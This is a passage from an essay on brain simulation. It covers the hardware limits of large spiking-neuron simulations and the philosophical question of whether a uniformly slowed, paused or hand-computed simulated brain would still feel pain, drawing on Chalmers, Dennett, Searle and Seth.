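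The program spends much of this time waiting for data. When a neuron fires, the program has to look up the neurons it connects to and add a number to each one's running total. The totals are scattered across memory, so fetching them takes far longer than adding to them. In measurements by Lu and colleagues, a chip that could in theory do 9 trillion operations per second did about 150 billion when adding up the currents in its neurons, and only 2 to 3 billion when delivering spikes.

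Kurth and colleagues saw the same problem on a much smaller machine. Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to the cores. The team first spread the work so that each core had a large cache to itself, and adding cores sometimes increased the speed more than proportionally. The simulation suddenly slowed when they added the 33rd core, because two cores then shared a cache for the first time.

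Spikes that travel between nodes cause further delays. CerebroSim runs as nearly 300,000 separate processes, and a typical process sends its spikes to about 19,000 others. The average message contains only 357 bytes. Network links work best with messages of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so sending these messages individually would use only about 4 per cent of a link's capacity.

With the usual method, every process receives many spikes that it doesn't need and must discard. Feng and colleagues reduce this waste by bundling messages that are going the same way. They also make use of the time that signals take to travel along nerve fibres. In their model, a spike takes effect an average of 76 steps after the neuron fires, so the program can send urgent spikes first and use any spare capacity for spikes needed later. The new method made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast.

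Many of the brain's connections run between distant regions, which makes this harder. To test how much this matters, Lu and colleagues built an artificial brain with the same number of neurons and synapses as their realistic version, but with each small block of tissue connected only to two neighbours. It ran much faster. For the realistic version, they wrote a program that puts strongly connected neurons on the same chip where possible, which cut the heaviest traffic between chips by up to half.

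No chip can finish a time step until the spikes it needs from other chips have arrived, so the simulation also runs only as fast as its slowest chip. If each chip had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being late in any given step, about one step in a hundred would be late with ten chips, and practically every step would be late with 14,012. In a simulation of a realistic brain, some chips are always late, because the busiest blocks of tissue have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as the quietest.

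These delays limit how much extra hardware can speed up a simulation. Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain on different numbers of nodes. Going from 2,304 nodes to 9,216 made the simulation about 3.7 times as fast, close to the ideal 4. Doubling the number again, to 18,432, made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because each node now finished its calculations before the messages arrived. A whole-brain simulation still got almost the full benefit of 18,432 nodes, because each node had twice as much work to do.

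Beyond some point, more nodes would not help at all. A message between two of LineShine's nodes takes at least 1.07 microseconds, however short it is. If the nodes have to exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, one biological second requires 10,000 exchanges, which take at least

10,000 × (1.07 × 10^-6) ≈ 0.01 seconds

So a brain simulated across this machine could run at most about a hundred times faster than a biological brain, even if the arithmetic took no time. A program could raise this limit somewhat by exchanging spikes less often between distant regions, because those spikes take longer to arrive anyway.

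The same limit is much more severe for a simulation of atoms, which needs about 10^15 steps per biological second. Neighbouring atoms on different nodes affect each other at every step, so the messages alone would take about 10^9 seconds, or 34 years, no matter how many nodes shared the work.

### What the large simulations leave out

None of the human-sized simulations is a copy of an individual brain. The Digital Brain comes closest, because the team based it on brain scans of one of its members. The scans divide his brain into blocks 3 millimetres wide, and a block of cortex contains about 830,000 neurons. The amount of grey matter in a block determines how many neurons it gets, and scans of the nerve fibres determine how likely the neurons in two blocks are to connect. The program then chooses the individual connections at random. Different random numbers would produce a different network,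 and neither network would contain the man's memories.

To copy his actual connections, someone would have to map every synapse, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has done this for a human brain. The largest piece imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. It is less than a millionth of a brain, and the images take up 1.4 petabytes. A computer identified about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but people had checked only 104 of the cells for errors in the original release.

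Even with better data, fitting a model to one person would take a lot of computing. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain modelling, says large spiking models are poorly suited to this because researchers need to run them many times with different settings. The Digital Brain's team avoided this by fitting a model with 200 million neurons and using the resulting settings for the full model.

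The neurons and synapses are also much simpler than real ones. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, each cortical neuron in the model receives input from about 1,000 synapses, although a real one can have 10,000. Spikes arrive without the delays of real nerve fibres, many types of receptor are missing, and the synapses do not change through learning. According to the paper, these omissions could make the model behave differently from a brain.

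CerebroSim includes the delays, but its synapses don't change either. Feng and colleagues use this to save memory. Instead of storing every synapse, the program can generate the same synapses for a neuron from a fixed random-number seed each time the neuron fires. In a test on less than 1 per cent of the brain, this and a more compact index cut the memory needed to about a fifth. The method works only because the connections are random and permanent. A real person's synapses would have to be stored, so a copy of that person's brain might need a larger machine than CerebroSim does.

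Nobody has shown that any of these simulations can produce a pain report. The closest result comes from a task in which the man whose brain the Digital Brain models looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they made him feel. The researchers worked out the input to his visual cortex from his brain scans and fed it into the model. They then used a separate statistical formula to predict his ratings from the simulated activity. The predictions correlated with his real ratings at 0.575, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

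The model had no way to speak or press a button, so it did not report anything. It matched his brain activity least well in the brainstem and other areas below the cortex, where correlations were about 0.35. Pain signals have to pass through these areas.

Feng and colleagues published examples of CerebroSim's activity from the primary somatosensory cortex, which responds to a stubbed toe in a real brain, but the examples show a brain at rest, with and without epilepsy. None shows a response to an injury.

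Simulations of a fruit fly's brain are further along in linking sensation to movement. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model with about 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected according to a map of a real fly's brain. They adjusted a single number so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fire at a realistic rate. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. A pain report would need a similar path from the toe to the muscles of the mouth, in a human brain with nearly 700,000 times as many neurons.

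### One biological second on different simulators

The next table shows how long various simulators would take to compute one second of brain activity. The four operation counts are the middle estimate for spikes at synapses and Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for spiking neurons, small molecules in cells, and all the molecules in the brain. The last figure is close to the one for atoms. Each time is the operation count divided by the simulator's speed. Because the simulated period is one second, the time in seconds is also the slowdown factor.

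| Simulator | Operations per second | 10^15 (spikes) | 10^18 (neurons) | 10^25 (chemistry in cells) | 10^43 (atoms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person with pencil and paper | 0.1 | 317 million years | 317 billion years | 3 × 10^18 years | 3 × 10^36 years |
| 8 billion people | 8 × 10^8 | 14 days | 40 years | 400 million years | 4 × 10^26 years |
| Laptop | 10^12 | 17 minutes | 12 days | 317,000 years | 3 × 10^23 years |
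| Fast graphics chip | 10^15 | 1 second | 17 minutes | 317 years | 3 × 10^20 years |
| LineShine, at the speed CerebroSim reached | 2.4 × 10^16 | 0.04 seconds | 41 seconds | 13 years | 10^19 years |
| Ideal supercomputer | 10^18 | 1 millisecond | 1 second | 116 days | 3 × 10^17 years |

The first row assumes that a person does one operation every 10 seconds and never sleeps. This pace is reasonable for adding two short numbers but optimistic for multiplying long ones. If a simulated second takes 10^15 operations, she would need about 317 million years to finish one, which is longer than the time since the first dinosaurs appeared. She would reach the cortex's first response to a stubbed toe after about 63 million years, and the simulated person would start to speak after about 240 million years.

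She would also have trouble finding the numbers she needed. The strengths of 3 × 10^14 synapses, at 1,000 numbers to a sheet, would fill 300 billion sheets of paper. Stacked in a single pile, the sheets would be 30,000 kilometres high, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. She would need to fetch a sheet each time a spike arrived at a synapse, or about 10^14 times. If each fetch took an hour, simulating the second would take over 10 billion years, nearly all of it spent fetching paper. Computers that simulate brains also spend much more time finding the numbers than adding them.

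The second row assumes that everyone on Earth can work at once without waiting for anyone else. But with one-millisecond steps, the simulation has 1,000 rounds, and nobody can start a round until the results of the previous one arrive. Each round takes each person about 20 minutes of arithmetic. If people mailed their results and the letters took a week, 1,000 rounds would take at least 19 years instead of 14 days.

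The figures for computers are also optimistic, because they assume that the laptop, the graphics chip and the ideal supercomputer never wait for data. The Digital Brain needs only about 3 × 10^15 operations and runs on hardware an eighth as fast as the ideal supercomputer, but it takes 65 seconds. A real supercomputer probably couldn't match the ideal machine's time of one millisecond, because with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, sending the messages alone would take about ten times as long.

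To simulate a brain atom by atom, even the ideal machine would need more than 20 million times the age of the universe. About 10^16 such machines working together could in principle cut this to a few decades, but delays in sending messages between them would prevent them from going much faster.

The table can also be used to check a claim that a commenter made in an online discussion of the pen-and-paper argument. The commenter wrote that someone simulating a brain by hand would live through billions of years for every simulated nanosecond. A nanosecond is a billionth of a second, so at 10^15 operations per biological second it takes

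10^15 × 10^-9 × 10 seconds = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds. At one operation every ten seconds, the clerk could do 3 × 10^15 operations in that time. If each simulated nanosecond took that many, the whole second would take 3 × 10^24, which is at least three billion times more than this kind of simulation needs. The claim is about right for a simulation that follows small molecules inside cells, because at 10^25 operations for the second, each nanosecond would take the clerk about 3 billion years.

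But the discussion started with a clerk who simulates a brain atom by atom. At that level of detail, each simulated nanosecond would take 3 × 10^27 years, so the commenter's figure is far too low.

In the simplest case, each step covers 0.1 milliseconds, or 100,000 nanoseconds, and would take the clerk about 32,000 years. The 116 days per nanosecond is only an average, since she would never compute a nanosecond separately. An atomic simulation would require her to compute a million steps for every nanosecond.

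## Whether a slowed simulation goes through the same process

A clerk who simulates a brain on paper is much slower than the brain and does only one thing at a time. Her slowness, her working in sequence and her use of paper might each help explain why spending 317 million years computing one second of a stubbed toe doesn't seem to produce anything like the pain. To isolate the effect of slowness, it helps to start with a brain that is slow in every part but otherwise normal.

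### What uniform slowing preserves

Let x(t) be the state of a brain at clock time t, and suppose it changes according to

dx/dt = f(x)

Here f gives the rate at which every voltage, chemical concentration and so on changes when the brain is in state x. Now imagine another brain whose state at time t is the one the original had at time t/k:

y(t) = x(t/k)

If k is 100, the new brain needs 100 seconds to reach the state that the original reaches in one, so k is the slowdown factor. Differentiating gives

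dy/dt = f(x(t/k)) ÷ k = f(y) ÷ k

The slowed brain therefore obeys the same law as the original, with every rate divided by k. It goes through all the same states in the same order.

A brain also receives input, I(t). With the input included, the original obeys dx/dt = f(x, I(t)), and the slowed brain has to obey

dy/dt = f(y, I(t/k)) ÷ k

So its input must be the original input played k times more slowly.

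Every rate must be divided by k. If k is 100, a nerve fibre that carried signals at 15 metres per second must carry them at 15 centimetres per second, and an ion channel that had a one-in-ten chance of opening within a millisecond must have that chance within 100 milliseconds. Voltages stay the same, and so does the number of spikes between the impact and the words "that hurts". Quantities measured per second of clock time fall, including the firing rate, the electric current through the membrane and the power the brain uses. The equation doesn't rule out a theory on which pain depends on one of these quantities.

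A digital simulation meets the condition easily, because moving the program to a slower processor leaves its update rule as it was.

### Why the slowed person would not notice

Suppose the person in the slowed brain began to think that time was passing slowly. That thought would be part of some state y(t), which is identical to x(t/k), so the same person at normal speed would have the same thought at time t/k. She might think this because she was bored, but the slowing can't cause it. Counting her heartbeats wouldn't reveal the slowing either, because they have slowed by the same factor.

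A simulated person could tell from an outside clock that she was running slowly. If she were slowed by a factor of 100, the minute hand would go round every 36 seconds of her time. But to see the clock she has to receive input at normal speed, and from then on she no longer goes through the same states as the original.

In *The China Brain* (1978), Ned Block imagined a billion people with two-way radios who together run a human mind for an hour. He considered the objection that nobody could hold a conversation with anything so slow, and replied that we might meet intelligent beings whom we could understand only through time-lapse films, and who could understand us only through slow-motion films. Block used this example of a billion people to argue against functionalism, and he doubted that they would jointly feel anything. But he did not base this doubt on their speed, and he thought it "crudely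 behavioristic" to treat the time scale as important.

Tomasik considers a mechanical computer that performs one operation every million years. He is inclined to say it could be conscious if it ran the right algorithm, because a mind whose inputs carried the same information as a human's couldn't tell what hardware it was running on.

The slowed person therefore thinks, remembers and says the same things at any speed. To conclude that she also feels the same, one has to assume that feelings can't change while thoughts stay the same.

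### Slowing living tissue by cooling it

Cooling slows chemical reactions, so neuroscientists can use it as a crude way to slow living tissue. Long and Fee (2008) did this with zebra finches in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*. A finch repeats a phrase of song that lasts between half a second and a second, and its timing varies by only about 1 per cent between performances. The researchers placed a small electric cooler over HVC, a brain region that helps to produce the song. All ten birds sang more slowly, by between 17 and 45 per cent, but the sounds themselves hardly changed. The phrase lengthened by an average of 2.8 per cent for each degree of cooling.

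When the researchers cooled RA, the next region in the pathway, by 10 degrees, they found no effect on timing after allowing for the slight cooling of HVC. The cold did affect RA's neurons, whose resting firing rate fell by a factor of 2.5 in anaesthetised birds. So the tempo seems to come largely from HVC. Long and Fee suggest that HVC's neurons set one another off like a line of dominoes, and that cold slightly delays each step.

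The rest of the bird stayed warm, so the slowing was not uniform. If the vocal organ had also slowed by 45 per cent, every note would have been about a third lower in pitch. Even within the song, the silent gaps stretched slightly more than the syllables.

Slowing one part of a brain can also change what the brain does. Goldin, Alonso and colleagues (2013), in *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway*, cooled the same region, HVC, in seven canaries. The songs stretched until HVC was about 5 degrees colder than normal. With further cooling, many syllables broke into shorter pieces, which became whole again when HVC warmed up. The syllables broke in four birds, but the researchers had not cooled the other three beyond 5 degrees. They propose that HVC drives breathing circuits with their own rhythm. In their model, these circuits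 might produce one breath for every two pulses from HVC. When the pulses become slow enough, the circuits switch to one breath per pulse, and a long syllable splits in two. The breathing circuits received slowed input but were not slowed themselves, so the equation does not imply that the song would stay the same.

The closest thing to uniform slowing in living tissue comes from a crab. A small group of its neurons produces a repeating three-part rhythm that controls the filtering of food. *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (Tang, Goeritz and colleagues, 2010) reports that this rhythm ran at 2.9 cycles per second at 23°C and 0.7 at 7°C. Although the rhythm was about four times slower at the lower temperature, each neuron fired at almost the same point in the cycle. The voltage recordings almost coincided when the team stretched them to the same length.

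Inside the cells, the match was less exact. Over 10 degrees, the rhythm's speed and the synaptic currents both changed by a factor of 2.3, as they should if everything slows equally. But the measured channels opened and closed 3 to 4 times more slowly, while the membrane's overall conductance fell by a factor of only about 1.6. So the cooled circuit went through the same process at the level of voltages and spikes, but not quite at the level of ion channels.

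Tang and colleagues also tested 1,270 model neurons that all fired in bursts at 23.5°C. They slowed every channel's opening and closing by the same factor, and only about 41 per cent of the models kept bursting at all temperatures with a steadily changing frequency and roughly the same proportions. This result doesn't count against the equation if, as it appears, the team left the strength of the currents unchanged. If they had divided every rate by the same number, including the rate at which currents charge the membrane, all 1,270 models would have kept their patterns.

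Real circuits have no such guarantee when temperature changes their speed. *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes a model of the crab's circuit with 31 conductances and 24 temperature sensitivities. It was virtually impossible to find values that preserved the rhythm by choosing them at random, so the study used a systematic search. According to *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, the timing within the cycle does shift with temperature in another species of crab, and its rhythm slows down again at 28°C.

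An obvious objection is that people who get very cold become confused and then lose consciousness. This is weak evidence about uniform slowing, because the cold must have changed the process in their brains as well as its speed. If it had slowed their brains uniformly, they would have gone on talking sensibly, only more slowly, instead of falling silent.

### The pencil-and-paper argument

The argument about the clerk has at least two versions. In one, from a 2010 online post, the author imagines simulating a woman called Simone atom by atom on an enormously powerful computer. When asked whether she is conscious, the simulated Simone says yes. The author was at first inclined to believe her, because it would be very strange for a perfect copy to say this and feel nothing. But the author could also do the whole calculation by hand, with enough pencils, paper and time. The simulated Simone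 would give the same answer, and this time the author didn't believe her, because it seemed absurd that marks on paper could bring a mind into existence.

The author concluded that the computer had seemed more convincing only because people imagine signals flashing along simulated nerves. The machine performs only logical operations, and their physical layout looks nothing like a brain's.

The version that Grilo reposted comes from Computational Functionalism Debate, a website that collects arguments for and against digital consciousness, and it puts more emphasis on the time involved. If functionalism is true, someone could produce the experience of being you at this second by writing out the right calculation. If the writing took a thousand years, the experience's clock duration (how long it lasts by an outside clock) would be a thousand years, but its felt duration (how long it seems to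 last to the one who has it) would be one second.

The website also describes ways a functionalist could respond. One is to accept that the paper system is conscious and deny that strangeness is evidence against a theory. According to the site, it would then be unfair to reject rival theories, such as the view that everything is slightly conscious, for being strange. Another is to require the calculation to be sufficiently concentrated in space and time, perhaps on thermodynamic grounds. This requirement might even lead to testable predictions, but the site describes it as hard to justify, and adopting it would mean giving up some of the usual reasons for being a functionalist.

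Commenters on the 2010 post complained that it leads readers to picture the wrong thing: one person at a desk, who is not Simone, and nobody else in the room. One commenter suggested playing the scene fast enough to talk with Simone. At that speed, the clerk would move too quickly to see, and streams of paper would constantly divide and merge. Speeding up the scene doesn't prove that the paper feels anything, but it discourages readers from looking for Simone's mind in the clerk, just as nobody expects to find a person's mind inside one of her neurons.

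Another commenter thought that cause and effect were too weak in the paper version, because a mark on paper does nothing unless someone chooses to act on it, whereas a voltage on a wire makes the next circuit respond. The commenter added that no real person would keep acting on the marks for so long. This is a fair doubt about human clerks, but it is not really about speed, since it would not apply to a machine that read and wrote the same marks reliably and just as slowly.

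The author later added a note admitting that the post was essentially an argument from incredulity. The post had rejected functionalism because it implied something that seemed too weird to be true.

### Adjusting one thing at a time

The best-known earlier example like the clerk's is in John Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating the symbols. Because the man understands nothing of the conversation, Searle claimed that following such rules never amounts to understanding.

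In a commentary published with the article in a later anthology, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter treated this room as one setting of a machine with five knobs. The knobs control what the simulation is made of, how finely it copies the brain, how large it is, what sort of "demon" carries out the steps, and how fast the demon works. Searle chose paper, coarse detail, a room-sized simulation, a human demon and a slow pace. Hofstadter remarked that it is hard to identify with a simulated woman who gives one answer per century. With a finer copy of the brain, each answer would take far longer than a century.

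The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer pass signals to one another. A tiny, extremely fast demon runs between them and stimulates each one exactly when it should receive a signal. Searle agreed that this woman still understands, because her neurons have the right causal powers and only need some help. Hofstadter then changed only the size and speed, enlarging her brain to the size of the Earth and the demon to the size of a person, and slowing the demon to a human pace. If the woman understood before, it is hard to see which of these changes would stop her from understanding.

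Searle could consistently say that she still understands and that the paper room does not, because the room is made of paper rather than neurons, but he would then be objecting to the material rather than the speed. The clerk's calculation differs from a brain in its material, its speed and the number of things that happen at once, so even someone who is certain that the calculation feels nothing can't tell from this case alone whether slowness is the reason.

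### The traveller in a fast spaceship

A reader who discussed the argument with Grilo thought that physics already provides examples of slow experience. In special relativity, everything aboard a spacecraft moving at nearly the speed of light, including a passenger's brain, runs slow as measured from Earth. At 99.995 per cent of the speed of light, one second of the passenger's pain would last 100 seconds on Earth clocks, but nobody would conclude that she feels nothing.

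Grilo answered that nothing has slowed from the passenger's point of view, since she ages normally by the clock in her cabin. Functionalists claim that a computation can be conscious even if it runs slowly by a clock right beside it, and space travel is not an example of that. The reader replied that measurements made from Earth are just as valid as those made on the ship.

Both of them are right about the physics. The reader's example defeats the idea that a brain can't be conscious if its processes are slow by somebody's clock. By that reasoning, the passenger could deny that people on Earth are conscious, because their brains run a hundred times slower as measured from her ship. But all observers agree on the time that passes along an object's own path, which physicists call proper time. The passenger's second of pain lasts one second of proper time, while a computer that takes 100 seconds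 to simulate the same pain goes through 100 seconds of it. Someone who thinks that experience depends on proper time can treat the two cases differently, so the analogy doesn't settle the matter.

Grilo suggested that frozen brains come closest to what functionalists have in mind, and he doesn't think they are conscious. But a brain stored in liquid nitrogen has practically stopped. It isn't going through the same process as a working brain, even slowly, so a functionalist has no reason to think it is conscious either.

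### Replacing neurons and turning a dial

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers argues for something close to functionalism by imagining surgeons who replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did. The person behaves normally throughout. If the brain made entirely of chips has no experience, the person's experience must have disappeared during the replacement. It could have vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, but it seems arbitrary that a single neuron should matter so much. Or it could have faded gradually, in which case someone halfway through would complain of a throbbing headache while feeling only a slight twinge. He would be rational and attentive, yet badly wrong about how much pain he felt. Chalmers finds both possibilities so implausible that he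 expects the brain made of chips to have the same experiences as the original.

He extends the argument to small people who do the neurons' work. They gradually take over one another's jobs and keep written records, until one of them does everything. He thinks the experience survives if the pattern of cause and effect does, but that the experience belongs to the whole system and not to the one remaining worker.

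However, the surgeons' chips have to keep pace with the neurons around them. Simulating a very simple model neuron takes about 5 operations per millisecond, so a clerk who replaced a single neuron would need 50 seconds for each millisecond of its activity. Her spikes would arrive far too late, and the rest of the brain would behave as if the neuron had died. Replacing parts one at a time therefore leads to a chip-based copy that runs at normal speed, but does not by itself lead to a slow one.

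Whether a slowed brain counts as a copy also depends on how one defines a copy. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, explains that Chalmers's principle covers systems that are in corresponding states at corresponding times. A slowed brain qualifies if "corresponding times" means the same stages of the process, but not if it means the same clock times.

A different series of small steps avoids the problem. Suppose the chip-based copy has a dial, and each click makes everything in it take 1 per cent longer, along with its inputs. The number of clicks needed for a slowdown factor of k is

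ln k ÷ ln 1.01

It takes 70 clicks to halve the speed, 463 to make the brain a hundred times slower and 1,389 to make it a million times slower. About 3,700 would slow it to the clerk's pace. At every setting, the person with the stubbed toe goes through the same states and says the same things.

If she feels pain at the start and none at the end, Chalmers's two possibilities apply again. A single click might switch off the pain, although it changes the speed by only 1 per cent. Or the pain might fade from one click to the next, while she continues to say, and apparently to believe, that it is as bad as ever. The dial improves on the chips because it leaves the brain's material unchanged. Changes similar to the first few clicks also occur in nature. *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* reports that the tempo of a finch's song shifts by about 3 per cent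 per degree as its brain temperature changes with the time of day and the bird's company. One degree therefore corresponds to about three clicks, though the finch's brain may not slow down evenly.

*Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) questions a related argument, in which switching between a neural circuit and an equivalent chip changes a person's experience each time. Schwitzgebel does not find it absurd that introspection would miss a real change if the signals reaching the front of the brain were exactly the same in both cases. His doubt also applies to the dial, because it leaves all the brain's internal signals the same. If he is right, the slowed person's report of no change is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

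Mogensen also replies to Chalmers by supposing that experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only neurons can make up a brain. After enough neurons are replaced, it becomes unclear whether the thing in the person's head is still a brain, and so whether he has any experience, but at no point does he definitely have a faded one. This reply would need some changes to apply to the dial, which doesn't alter the material. A critic could say that a pattern has to unfold within roughly a certain time to count as an experience, with no sharp limit. That would be consistent, but the critic would have to explain why the limit should depend on clock time at all.

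Slowing the brain with the dial gives Chalmers's small workers time to take on more neurons. At half speed, each worker can do the jobs of two neurons, and when the brain is slowed by a factor of 86 billion, one worker can do them all, as the clerk does. Combining jobs changes more than the speed, because neurons that used to change at the same time now change one after another. Someone who objects to serial execution should therefore object when workers start doing more than one neuron's job, but could accept any amount of slowing alone.

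### Pauses and shared processors

Computers rarely slow a program evenly. More often they stop it, do something else and continue. The equation can describe this too. Let s(t) be how far the simulated brain has got in its own time by clock time t. Then y(t) = x(s(t)), and

dy/dt = f(y) × ds/dt

If a simulation runs k times slower than real time throughout, then ds/dt is always 1/k, where s is simulated time and t is real time. During a pause, ds/dt is zero, so the state doesn't change until the program continues. The simulated brain still goes through every state in the right order, whatever the pattern of stops and starts, as long as its inputs arrive at the same points in simulated time.

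ImperialViolet's *Why you should believe John* (2007), a blog post, gives the example of two people simulated on one computer. The processor alternates between them every few hundred milliseconds, so each runs at half speed. Neither calculation uses the other's numbers. One person might have stubbed a toe while the other was enjoying a meal, and neither would notice the interruptions.

A functionalist who identifies experience with a process would say that nothing is felt during the gaps, because the process isn't happening. If the processor stopped halfway through the word "hurts" and started again a year later, the simulated person would finish the word without noticing the gap. Surgeons do something similar to living brains during certain operations on the aorta, when they cool the patient to about 18°C and stop the circulation for up to about half an hour. Electrical activity in the brain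 largely ceases, and patients usually wake up with their memories. However, they are under anaesthetic before and after, so nobody has been stopped in the middle of a pain and restarted.

Ordinary experience might also have gaps. Mogensen notes that some researchers take seriously the idea that consciousness consists of separate frames with nothing in between. We wouldn't notice the gaps, because we would have no experience during them. If this is how brains work, an ordinary pain can contain interruptions. The same reasoning weakens the case against the sudden disappearance of experience that Chalmers describes, because someone whose experience stopped completely could not notice that it was missing.

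If pauses destroyed experience, almost no digital simulation could have experiences, even a fast one, because processors repeatedly stop to wait for data.

ImperialViolet's post also considers a computer that stores a simulated brain's whole state as one enormous number. Suppose the computer stops simulating and instead adds 1 to this number repeatedly, returning to zero after the maximum. It will eventually reach the brain's next state, and much later the one after that. Along the way, it will pass through every possible state of every brain that fits in the same memory. If long gaps between states don't matter, the post suggests, all those people would live every possible life.

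A functionalist can accept that a simulation with pauses goes through the same process without accepting that a counter does. After a pause, the program computes its next state from the stored one and any signals from the toe. If the foot had missed the door frame, the simulated brain would have gone through different states, but the counter would have gone through the same numbers.

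## Whether pain depends on real time or on the hardware

A slow simulation can go through the same states as a brain, with each state producing the next, and still lack something that pain requires. It might be too slow to protect a body. It might change in steps, while a brain changes continuously, or run on hardware whose parts affect one another in the wrong way. Its activity might be too spread out in space and time. People often raise these objections together, but a simulation that ran as fast as a brain would still face the ones that aren't about speed.

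### Pain as protection for a body

Pain makes people pull away from whatever is hurting them and look after the injured part while it heals. Pulling away only helps if it happens soon enough. People can react to a painful laser pulse in about 0.35 seconds. A simulated brain that took an hour to withdraw a hand from a hot stove would be about 10,000 times slower, and the hand would be ruined long before it moved. Someone who defines pain as the state that protects the body in this way could say that such a brain has no pain.

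The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that speed is essential to intelligence. He imagined two machines running the same program, one made of beer cans and string and a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the world. He wrote that we may therefore call the fast one a mind and deny that the slow one is. He compared the slow machine to an error-free missile-defence program that runs a thousand times too slowly to hit a missile.

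However, Dennett thought that speed matters only relative to the surroundings. If everything important in the environment happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. He wasn't sure that slowing the outside world made sense, but it is easy for a simulated brain, because the program can simulate the foot and the door frame at the same slow pace. The simulated foot then still moves away in time to avoid further damage.

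A simulated foot may not need protecting, but that objection applies equally to a program that runs in real time.

Even in a slow simulated brain, pain could serve some of its purpose if the brain were connected to a real body. Suppose a sprained ankle takes two weeks to heal. At a slowdown factor of 65, which the Digital Brain has reached, the simulated person would live through about five hours in that time. She could notice the ankle and keep her weight off it. At a factor of 10,000, she would live through only about two minutes.

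It is also doubtful that pain has to help a person escape harm in order to hurt. People with kidney stones and people who are paralysed can feel pain even when they can't pull away from its source. Dennett mentions a suggestion that some people with Parkinson's disease have brains that are terribly slow but otherwise normal. He uses it to show how disabling slowness is, but surgeons would still give such a patient an anaesthetic because they would expect the operation to hurt.

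Making pain depend on control of a body would have another odd result. Suppose a slowed person is in agony in a simulated room, and a technician replaces the room with a device that happens to send her the same signals. Her pain would stop because she no longer controls a body, but her brain would be unchanged, so she would go on thinking and saying that she was in pain.

Dennett's argument also gives a reason to think hardware matters. He cites an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the time. If neurons also compute with the molecules inside them, perhaps only living tissue could be fast enough. He was prepared to bet that anything as clever in real time as C-3PO from *Star Wars* would have an organic brain. That bet looks riskier now that a single graphics chip can do 10^15 operations per second. But in his view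 biology matters only because it is fast, so a machine that was fast enough would not need living tissue. He was writing about intelligent control and left consciousness for another occasion.

### Continuous time and digital steps

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living things can be conscious. Part of his case concerns time. He uses Alan Turing's definition of computation as applying a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols, one step after another. This definition fixes the order of the steps but not how long they take. Seth's later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, says that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps and the computation would be the same. Brains are different, he says, because living cells must constantly work against their own decay in continuous physical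 time. Experience also seems continuous to him.

Seth lists several things in the brain that may not be computation in Turing's sense, including electromagnetic fields, fine differences in timing, and chemicals that spread freely through the tissue. Nitric oxide, for instance, passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement for a neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent harmful chemicals from their own metabolism from building up, and it is unclear what a silicon chip, which has no metabolism, could do instead.

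A uniformly slowed brain keeps all of this, since its voltages still change continuously, its nitric oxide still spreads, and its spikes keep the same relative timing. Slower repair would kill its cells if damage continued at the normal rate, but uniform slowing also slows the damage. Similarly, doctors can cool a patient before stopping the circulation because cold cells need less oxygen.

A digital simulation lacks these things even if it runs at biological speed, because it still moves in steps. So Seth's argument counts against digital steps. It would count against slowness only if experience needed a particular rate of change, measured by an outside clock. By the standard of this argument, BrainScaleS, whose analogue circuits run 10,000 times faster than biology, would come closer to a brain than a digital simulation running at biological speed. Seth thinks artificial consciousness becomes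 more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

Whether digital steps matter is harder to decide. A computer's voltages also change continuously, but Seth could answer that its designers try to make the details of those changes irrelevant. A defender of simulation could point out that shorter steps bring the simulated voltages as close to the real ones as anyone likes, and that a brain is too noisy to use infinitely fine differences. Seth accepts that computers can approximate continuous processes, but he argues that a close approximation guarantees consciousness only if consciousness is a computation, which is in dispute. He says he has no decisive argument for his own view either, and that it is a minority position.

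It is also unclear how much of Seth's case is about life. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on his article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) makes the related complaint that people who hold such views do not always make clear which property computers lack, or why it matters.

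In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, drawing on the fly researcher Bruno van Swinderen, says he thinks experience may depend on how spikes and slower electrical rhythms in the brain affect each other. In these larger rhythms, ions move back and forth across many cells' membranes without setting off a spike. The rhythms make spikes more or less likely, and spikes alter the rhythms. If a neuron fires slightly later, it may join a different group of active neurons. Godfrey-Smith thinks a computer can't reproduce this two-way influence by writing numbers to memory addresses, however quickly it does so.

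That last point shows that he isn't objecting to slowness. If a brain with a rhythm of 40 cycles per second slowed down a hundredfold, the rhythm would drop to 0.4 cycles per second, but each neuron would still fire at the same point in the cycle and join the same group. The slowing would matter only if the frequency itself did. Some older theories linked consciousness to rhythms of around 40 cycles per second, but Christof Koch, one of the scientists who proposed this, has since told Nautilus that he isn't enthusiastic about assigning a function to particular frequencies, let alone an experience.

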